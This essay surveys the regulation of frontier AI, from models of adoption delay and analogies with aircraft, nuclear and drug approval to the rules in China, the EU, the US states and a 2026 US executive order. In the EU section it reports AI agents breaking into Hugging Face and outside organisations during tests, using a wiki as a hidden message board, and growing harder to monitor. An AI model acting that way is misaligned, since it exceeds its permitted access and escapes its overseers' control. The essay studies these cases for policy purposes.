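Approval in advance makes more sense if the regulator can learn something during the delay. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied a technology that could spread through every sector of the economy and speed up growth, but might also prove disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it. Society doesn't know at the start whether there will be a disaster, and grows more confident that there won't be with each year that passes without one.

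Their condition for adopting the technology in a given sector is, in words,

extra output now > μ × λ × η × the loss if the sector is stuck

where μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot go back. In their illustration these start at 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to half a per cent a year. That sounds small, but the loss on the right-hand side includes all the future years in which the sector would be stuck. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls from 20% to about 8%, and more sectors can safely adopt.

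With these numbers, the technology takes about 40 years to reach the whole economy if it adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. A more powerful technology should spread more slowly because its harms grow along with its abilities. At the 4% annual discount rate used in the calculation, the present value of a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year is about 71 times the first year's loss. If the loss grows by 3.8% a year, its present value is 500 times the first year's loss.

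The difference between 71 and 500 also shows how sensitive the answer is to the inputs. The growth rate is only 0.2 percentage points below the discount rate, so small changes can have a large effect, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the values are. They also assume that, in every sector, the damage after a disaster exceeds what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth becomes a reason for faster adoption. The 40-year figure is not a reliable timetable for AI, but the reason for caution remains if an AGI-level system could do harm in proportion to its abilities and people could not stop using it.

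They show that a government can improve on an unregulated market by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while letting other sectors adopt it freely. This remedy restricts where the technology is used instead of relying on a single approval decision for each model, and it would not stop a user who ignores the ban.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption that society learns merely by waiting, since some harms may appear only when people use the technology. In his model, if AI is harmful and 30% of possible users have adopted it, there is a 30% chance of discovering the harm by the next period, and with no users there is no chance. If society can reverse adoption, it should therefore adopt quickly, even at some expected loss in the short run, and stop if harm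 appears. If adoption is irreversible, someone who expects AI to be good on balance should go more slowly. Someone who expects it to be bad may still want a small trial.

Altman made much the same argument, without the mathematics, in a 2025 interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues. He accepted that AI's risks were real but thought the only proper way to address them was to "ship product and learn". That is reasonable for the harms Gans mostly has in mind, such as lost jobs and misinformation. But Gans sets aside the catastrophic risks that people associate with AGI, where there might be no clear warning before the harm occurs.

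A limited release is a compromise between approval in advance and penalties afterwards. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a trial with a limited group of users, then use the results to decide between full release and withdrawal. They report that people often doubted that companies would hold back a product to learn about risks to society. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its model Claude Mythos. In the analysis by Guerreiro and colleagues, companies still restrict releases too little unless required to, because they don't count all the harm to others.

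In their analysis, such a trial does little harm because harm to outsiders rises in proportion to the number of users, so admitting 1% of users causes 1% of the harm. That may be roughly right for misinformation, but if a model can help to build a weapon, a single user may be enough to do the harm. Vetting the trial's participants then matters more than keeping their number small.

### What happened with aircraft

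Salvador modelled Heron's review on aircraft certification, which has helped to make flying very safe. Like much regulation, certification began with a disaster. Mark and Scher trace the FAA's creation to the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon, and they doubt that society could safely wait for misaligned AI to cause a similar disaster before regulating AI.

The FAA has always let manufacturers certify some components, and it expanded the practice in 2005. Henry and colleagues cite a 2015 government audit that found one manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. The 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's best-selling airliner, went from first flight to certification in 394 days.

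Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about this software.

The FAA had every power that supporters of AI licensing want, including the power to refuse a certificate, demand more tests and ground an aircraft, but it didn't have an accurate account of what the software did. Delegation probably wasn't the only cause, since the FAA certified many safe aircraft under the same arrangement. But an AI regulator would depend at least as much on developers' staff and would have far less experience to help it spot an omission.

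The crashes also show the limits of acting afterwards. The US government grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and grounding it earlier would have saved the 157 people on board. Liability had not prevented the disaster either, although Boeing was rich, easy to identify and certain to face lawsuits, and so met two of Shavell's main conditions for liability to work. One case cannot show that penalties don't work in general.

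### What happened with nuclear power

Mark and Scher regard American nuclear licensing as a useful model because it requires built-in features to prevent accidents. For a frontier model, these might include keeping it on computers with no outside connection and preventing anyone from copying its weights elsewhere. A government might also rely on licences more than lawsuits when, as with nuclear power, an accident could cost more than the operator owns. American law has also limited nuclear operators' liability since 1957.

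Critics of licensing see nuclear power as a warning. The United States has built very few reactors in recent decades. The two newest, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate. Regulation was not the only cause, since the main contractor went bankrupt during construction and cheap natural gas had made new reactors less attractive. It's hard to say how much of the stagnation lighter regulation would have prevented.

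The more important lesson concerns the zero in the decision rule. When a country does not build a reactor, it still needs electricity, and if the electricity comes from coal, the pollution kills people. Refusal can therefore have a cost of its own. If R is the value of what happens after a refusal, the regulator should approve when

p < (B − R) / (B + H)

Suppose that refusing one company's model sends its customers to a less careful competitor, making R equal to −2. In the original example, the threshold rises from just under 1% to about 1.2%, so the untested system, at 2%, should still not be released. R would have to fall to −10.2 for releasing it untested to be as good as refusing it. The claim that "someone else will do it anyway" is therefore relevant, but it has to be quantified, and the number depends on whether other developers face the same rule.

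### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Drug approval is the example politicians cite most readily. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, who directed the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new AI models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. Drugs go through laboratory and animal studies, then three phases of human trials. The first phase is small and mainly tests safety, the second is larger and tests dose and signs of benefit, and the third uses large trials that usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA reviews the results and continues to collect reports of side effects after approval.

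Its best-known success came just before the 1962 amendments, when FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up the sedative thalidomide because the company's evidence did not satisfy her. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries, where doctors were already prescribing it. No later penalty could have undone that harm, and Congress responded by strengthening the law.

The harm done by requiring approval in advance is harder to see. Henry and colleagues give an average of 12 years from the start of pre-clinical testing to approval, and some patients die waiting for drugs that turn out to work. These patients can't be identified as easily as the victims of a bad approval. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, shows that a regulator that will be judged in hindsight may delay or limit an approval even when it isn't waiting for new information. Since 1992 drug companies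 have paid fees that help to fund reviewers, and the FDA has accepted target dates for its decisions. Reviews are faster, but most of the delay remains because the trials take far longer than the FDA's deliberations.

Other controls are still needed after approval. Merck's painkiller Vioxx passed the FDA's review, but a court later found the company's warnings to doctors inadequate given the heart risks it had learned about. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that FDA approval does not protect a drug's maker from lawsuits under state law, though a year earlier it had given makers of approved medical devices much more protection. An AI law would also have to settle how far approval protects developers from lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that meeting a safety standard should sometimes replace liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

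Frontier models are too different from drugs for the comparison to hold. A drug has a fixed formula, dose and stated use, while a frontier model has countless uses and its developer may update it every few weeks. Patients in a trial bear most of a drug's risks themselves, so researchers can measure the harm by monitoring them. Monitoring a model's users could miss harm to other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack that the model helped carry out. Drug side effects also occur without anyone trying to cause them, whereas attackers will search for a request that the model's testers forgot.

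These are good reasons not to copy the FDA's methods, but they don't rule out approval. By 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe*. It could do so partly because each had a defined medical purpose. A regulator of general-purpose models could ask an equally narrow question, such as whether a model gives substantial help with a serious cyberattack, and leave the quality of the model's legal advice to customers and courts. A Just Security article, by a contributor who works for a centre that had proposed mandatory review, argues that the American government's benchmark for cyber capabilities could be the basis of such a system.

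*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* raises a different objection, that people could lose more from a delay to a frontier model than from a delay to a treatment, because the model might speed up work across the whole economy. That would make B very large. But people can keep using the previous model while a regulator reviews the new one, so they lose only the difference between the two. With a three-month review, they go without that improvement for three months. If every new model went through the same review, each would arrive three months late, but the delays would not add up unless developers had to wait for one approval before starting the next model. The loss could be much greater for the first AGI-level system if it could do valuable work that no earlier model could. Regulators would also have the least experience to draw on when estimating H for that system.

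## What do China, the European Union and others require before release?

Among the big AI markets, only China makes companies pass a government review before they offer a chatbot to the public. The review mainly concerns what the chatbot will write, and officials learn little from it about whether a model could help with a cyberattack. The European Union has rules aimed at that kind of danger, but a developer can release a model there without waiting for an answer. In December 2026 the position is roughly this:

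| Place | Does release need permission? | What the developer must do first | What the government can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, for services open to the public | Pass safety tests and complete a filing | Take the service down |
| European Union | No | Notify the Commission, assess risks, send a report | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model; fine the developer |
| South Korea | No | Assess risks, for the largest models | Order corrections; impose small fines |
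| India | No, though the government briefly demanded it in 2024 | Nothing specific to frontier models | Apply general internet law |
| Britain | No | Nothing, though some developers volunteer for tests | Apply the laws of each sector |
| California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | No | Publish a safety framework | Mainly impose fines |

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023, according to China Daily. They require anyone offering a service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation" to assess its safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials apply this wording to almost any chatbot that the public can use, though it could be read more narrowly. The measures don't cover a company that develops or uses a model without offering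 it to people in China.

In China, companies wait for the regulator to accept their filing before they open a service, so filing works as a permission requirement in practice. The Chinese word for it, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, which sounds more like notice than approval.

Baidu's Ernie Bot was one of the first chatbots to go through the process. Baidu had presented it in March 2023, but for months most people could only join a waiting list. On 31 August, 16 days after the measures took effect, Baidu opened it to everyone with the regulator's agreement. SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu AI launched chatbots in the same batch. The process took longer than 16 days, because companies had been able to prepare since April, when the CAC published a draft of the rules.

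A company that has trained its own model now applies through the CAC's provincial office, which passes the application to the national office. Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor of compliance advice, says the process usually takes three to six months. The company submits its own safety assessment, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and the rules its staff followed when labelling training data. Someone who builds an app on another company's filed model needs only a local registration, which takes two or three months and relies mostly on the earlier filing.

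The tests follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. An English version is available from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but applicants can hardly ignore it when the regulator uses it to judge filings. Tech Jack Solutions gives these pass marks:

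- **Training data.** Reviewers check 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. An automated check of a tenth of the data must find more than 98% acceptable.
- **Answers.** The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 safety risks. Testers put 1,000 to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- **Refusals.** The company prepares at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse. Testers try 300, and the model must refuse at least 95%.
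- **Keywords.** The company keeps a list of at least 10,000 and updates it every week.

There is also a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, so a company can't pass by training its model to refuse everything.

Most of this concerns content. Eight of the 31 risks are breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* describes a draft of the standard as mainly a way to stop output that the Communist Party objects to, from pornography and defamation to criticism of its monopoly on power. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* reaches a similar conclusion about the rules for training data, which rest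 on the theory that a model that never sees forbidden material should not produce it ("safe in, safe out").

The pass marks suit that purpose. A model can pass even if it gives 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and complies with 15 of the 300 requests it should refuse. A censor can tolerate those failures, especially if a keyword filter catches some of them, but the result would be terrible if the 15 requests were for help making a pathogen.

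Dangerous capabilities are a minor part of the Chinese rules. The earlier *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, from 2024 and available from the Emerging Technology Observatory, obliged providers to pay close attention to long-term risks. These included models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The document set no test or pass mark for any of these risks. Chinese officials may well examine frontier models for such abilities in private, but no public rule makes a release depend on the result.

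### How much China's filings can tell other governments

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, with another 955 apps registered locally, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator accepted 133 of those services in September and October. Foreign companies also go through the filing process. Apple completed a filing in November to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline alongside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

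So a government can make a whole industry wait for permission without stopping it from growing, and critics of approval regulation should take that seriously. But it's weak evidence that officials could judge dangerous capabilities at a similar speed. Nobody could give two models a day the kind of review Salvador designed for Heron. The CAC can work at that pace because applicants do most of the testing themselves and because it can learn most of what it wants to know from a bank of questions.

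The regulator can also enforce the rule after release. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that it may take down a public service that has not completed its filing, particularly one with many users or illegal output. App stores have to check a service's compliance before listing it. *人工智能月刊* (2026), from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports the CAC's July 2026 announcement that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products. That is over ten times the number of services filed, which suggests that many companies launch before filing, although the total probably includes many small apps.

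China has extra rules for companion chatbots. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, providers of services that imitate a human personality have had to watch for signs of dependence or extreme emotion in users and intervene since 15 July 2026. Chambers adds that such a service needs a further security assessment once it passes a threshold such as a million registered users. Frontier regulation could sensibly borrow this design, since the checks increase with the number of people exposed.

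China's pre-release review has two large gaps. A company can train a powerful model and use it internally without any filing, because it isn't offering a service to the public. For the same reason, it can probably also publish the model's weights online, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. The review therefore covers hosted chatbots, which the government could shut down anyway, but probably not open-weight releases, which no one can undo.

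A planned AI law might change this. The state planning agency said on 31 July 2026 that it would speed up the legislation (IT之家, 2026, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*). Officials gave more detail in November. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, describes a law covering data, computing power, algorithms and key applications, with safety standards for both the development and use of AI systems. Some of the reports link the standards to fears that AI could escape human control. The law would extend the current rules, which apply only to public services, but officials gave no timetable, and the published outline would not require approval for a model because of its capabilities.

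### The European Union

The EU AI Act's requirements depend first on the model and its dangers. Suppose Northlight, the imaginary developer of Heron, wants to sell the model in Europe. Training Heron took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, thirty times the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

Northlight must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that Heron will cross the threshold. It may learn this well before training ends. It then has to test the model, partly by attacking it, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties are broad, so a Code of Practice from July 2025 explains them in more detail. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets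 its obligations another way. According to the Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed.

Under the Code, Northlight must write a safety framework that sets out how it will measure risks, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides the work of those responsible into overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. Every signatory must analyse four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These dangers are far closer to what people fear from AGI-level systems than anything in the Chinese tests.

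Before launch, Northlight also writes a report that describes Heron's test results and safeguards and explains why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, should have the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter version by then and the full one up to 15 working days later. Northlight doesn't have to wait for a response, and the office isn't required to give one, so officials may object to the report only after Heron is on sale.

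### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The Commission's powers over these developers date from 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists them by article. Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents, and under Article 92 it can access and evaluate a model. Article 93 lets it require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving a misleading answer or refusing access.

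The EU AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a company withdraw a model, and fine the company if it does not comply. The two sides would usually talk first, and the company could offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only when those fail.

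So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal letters to 24 August. More than 30 companies received one. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, found the letters more complicated than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. On 11 September, after a run of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen believes this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency had obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

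In October the AI Office asked OpenAI how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic how one of its models had got into three outside organisations, both during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a report that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the office found them insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

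On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not announced any restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model.

Four months is too short a time to call this timid, but developers have had little reason so far to expect a recall.

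The Commission also depends on companies to tell it about incidents. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from "a company blog post" (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In a later case, OpenAI's agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. OpenAI filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when, and Cornelißen cites press reports that the company's leaders had known for weeks before confirming it publicly.

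### Models that never reach the market

Both cases in the October letters happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents them as a test of this question. The gap comes from the Act's definitions. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, as Zhang explains in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026). The duties to test, report and secure a model all fall on its "provider", defined as someone who places a model on the market. If the Act is read literally, a developer could lose control of an unreleased model and have no duty under these articles to report it.

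People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption for research itself. That is plausible for a company like OpenAI, which sells many models in Europe and has signed a Code that asks for risk assessment during development. The argument is much weaker against a developer that uses an AGI-level system only internally and never offers it to European customers. Such a company could argue that the Act doesn't apply to the system at all, and it might win under the current wording.

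Staffing is also a problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the campaign group Pour Demain for at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain also helped write an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises. The letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Pour Demain and Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, both campaign for strict enforcement, but the complaint is hard to dispute, because 36 people can read a developer's report but can probably repeat only a few of the tests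 behind it.

### The part of the Act that the EU delayed

The AI Act requires something closer to approval for particular uses of AI, but not for frontier models. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as one that ranks job applicants, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. In most cases the provider does the check itself, but for some products, such as many medical devices, an independent body has to agree.

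In 2026 the EU postponed this part of the law through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. Gao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other laws already regulate. The amendment did not delay the powers over general-purpose models, so the EU began to supervise frontier models more than a year before it will require checks on hiring software. Most people expected the reverse order when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021.

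### India, South Korea and Britain

India introduced a permission rule in March 2024 and dropped it two weeks later. On 1 March its IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering Indian users any "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI model. Ministers were angry with Google, whose Gemini chatbot had given an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. After start-up founders and investors protested, the minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said within days that the advisory applied to large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that required warning labels instead of permission.

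The advisory would have been hard to carry out even without the protests. It named no test that a model had to pass and set no deadline for a decision. Its legal basis was also doubtful, because the rules it cited govern online platforms and contain no licensing scheme for AI. Every model is somewhat unreliable, so officials could have applied the advisory to any model or to none. In November 2025 the government published guidelines that favour existing laws over a new AI statute.

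South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on AI, took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report to the science ministry on how they do so. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, but developers don't need its consent to release a model. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines while companies adjusted. The fine is negligible for a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, so any pressure to comply must come from the ministry's orders and bad publicity.

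Britain has the most experienced government testers, but it has no law on frontier AI for them to enforce. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe how successive governments preferred to let existing regulators oversee AI where it is used, such as in banking or medicine, and did not regulate the models themselves. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to legislate for the most powerful models. It had not done so by mid-2025, when the paper was written, and Parliament does not appear to have passed such a law since.

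The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023, tests models with their developers' agreement but cannot require developers to fix the problems it finds. Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI. They also acknowledge that Britain is in a weak position because it has less influence over the companies than America and a smaller market than Europe. If a British regulator refused to approve a model, the developer could launch it everywhere else and lose relatively little.

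### The American states

In the United States, the only laws written specifically for frontier developers are state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The laws are similar because California's was the model for the other two, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

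California trusts companies to design their own precautions and makes them disclose enough for officials to check. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York also requires a framework and sets the same revenue threshold.

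California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York requires a report within 72 hours. A shorter deadline will get officials involved while an incident is still going on, but the first reports will probably contain more guesses.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state does. Because the audit is annual, it will examine how the company works and will not delay the release of any particular model. A developer could release several models between audits.

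The US state fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By comparison, the European maximum for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million. A lab determined to release a model could treat the state fines as a minor expense. They may still matter indirectly, because a finding that a company broke its own published framework would be useful evidence for anyone who later sued it.

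These laws go further than Europe's in regulating internal deployment. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. California's compute threshold also counts the operations used in later rounds of training, so a company can't stay below it by splitting a training run into stages. Zhang notes that the Illinois law explicitly covers development as well as deployment. In both states, however, companies don't have to meet the main publication requirement until deployment, so an official might know that a company was using a worrying model internally and have no power to stop it.

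*Trust but Verify* defends this as a way out of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described, because disclosure gives the government facts on which to base firmer rules later. The paper concedes that California needs better evaluators and fuller incident reports, and that the law isn't ready for AI that automates AI research. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, so readers may discount its confidence in company-written frameworks a little. Its argument is still good if there is time for later rules. If AGI-level systems arrive in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, New York will have received less than a year of incident reports and Illinois will have had no audits.

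None of the three laws requires a licence or lets a state official refuse a release. Two earlier bills came closer. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general ask a court to step in. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature approved in June 2025, contained a similar ban, but it was removed in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. Under either bill, the developer would have made the first judgement about whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state would have had to persuade a court that the developer was wrong. The American officials who stopped a frontier model in June 2026 were federal.

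## How did the United States come to review models before release?

Those officials worked for President Trump, who had begun his second term by abolishing the main federal requirement on frontier developers. Joe Biden had created that requirement in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act. A company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to report its training plans, who held the weights and how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report the location and power of very large computing clusters.

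The order required only notice and gave officials no power to stop a release. Donald Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal it, and did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Some testing continued by agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier arrangements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a Commerce Department agency access to major new models before and after release. The agency's testers now work in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results.

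### Mythos and the cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software weaknesses with little human help. Anthropic chose to release it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces the government's change of course to this announcement. That is plausible, because officials who had little patience for warnings about AGI already understood why a tool for breaking into banks and power stations was a problem, and they could not count on the next company to withhold such a model. By May, Kevin Hassett was comparing the vetting of new models to the approval of drugs.

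The administration drafted an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra 69 days after it first released GPT-5.6, so a 90-day review of GPT-5.6 could have lasted longer than that model's time as the company's best.

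Trump was due to sign the order in late May, but the White House withdrew it at the last minute, after technology executives had arrived for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May. The version Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). BGR identifies two important differences in the signed order, which cut the government's access from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult.

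The companies that had asked for 14 days got about four-fifths of the reduction they wanted. Their objections probably mattered, though the White House may have had other reasons for cancelling the ceremony.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review. They first had to develop a classified benchmark to test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify.

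The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can work together to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

The 30 days come before release to those partners, and the order doesn't set the length of time between that release and the public one. A developer that follows the whole procedure could therefore wait considerably longer than a month before a general launch. Officials could also finish early, since 30 days is a maximum. A Chinese filing or an FDA drug review usually takes much longer than 30 days.

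A month makes more sense as a head start for defenders than as time to judge a model. Much of the order is about defence. It created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software weaknesses and distributing fixes. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital that can fix its systems during those weeks benefits whatever the reviewers think of the model. But the order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in the next year's budget.

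Because the benchmark is secret, developers can't train a model to do well on its questions. But the secrecy makes the rule hard to plan for, since a developer may not know whether a model is covered until officials say so. The benchmark also tests only cyber capabilities. A model that could help to make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, whereas developers that follow the European Code have to analyse both dangers.

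The order also sets no safety standard that a model must meet and gives officials no new power to act on what they find, so it is not approval regulation. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That clause limits only what officials may do under that one section. Another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models.

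The government was also becoming a bigger customer for the models it was reviewing. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models broadly available to agency staff. Such an agency has reason both to want a new model quickly and to delay its release to everyone else. TechTarget, in its guide to the order, doubted that review would be voluntary in practice for companies that work for federal agencies or are bidding for contracts.

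### The twelve-day wait for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it released the model that day to a small group of trusted partners and gave the government their names. OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and that they had asked it to limit the initial release. Altman called this "bad news" and promised to work with the government towards a general release as fast as possible. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

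Officials were improvising because the framework wasn't due until 1 August, and GPT-5.6 did not go through the steps set out in the order. Under the order, the government has a month with a model before partners receive it, but partners already had GPT-5.6 while officials were deciding whether to allow its public release.

Twelve days is a short delay if officials had found something worrying, and a limited preview is a sensible way to gain time. What they found, if anything, is not public. OpenAI might also have been less willing to wait if Anthropic had not lost two models to export controls two weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI noticed what happened to Anthropic, though no document proves it. OpenAI would almost certainly have launched more widely without the request, because a company doesn't usually announce its own launch plan as bad news.

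### An unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish it.

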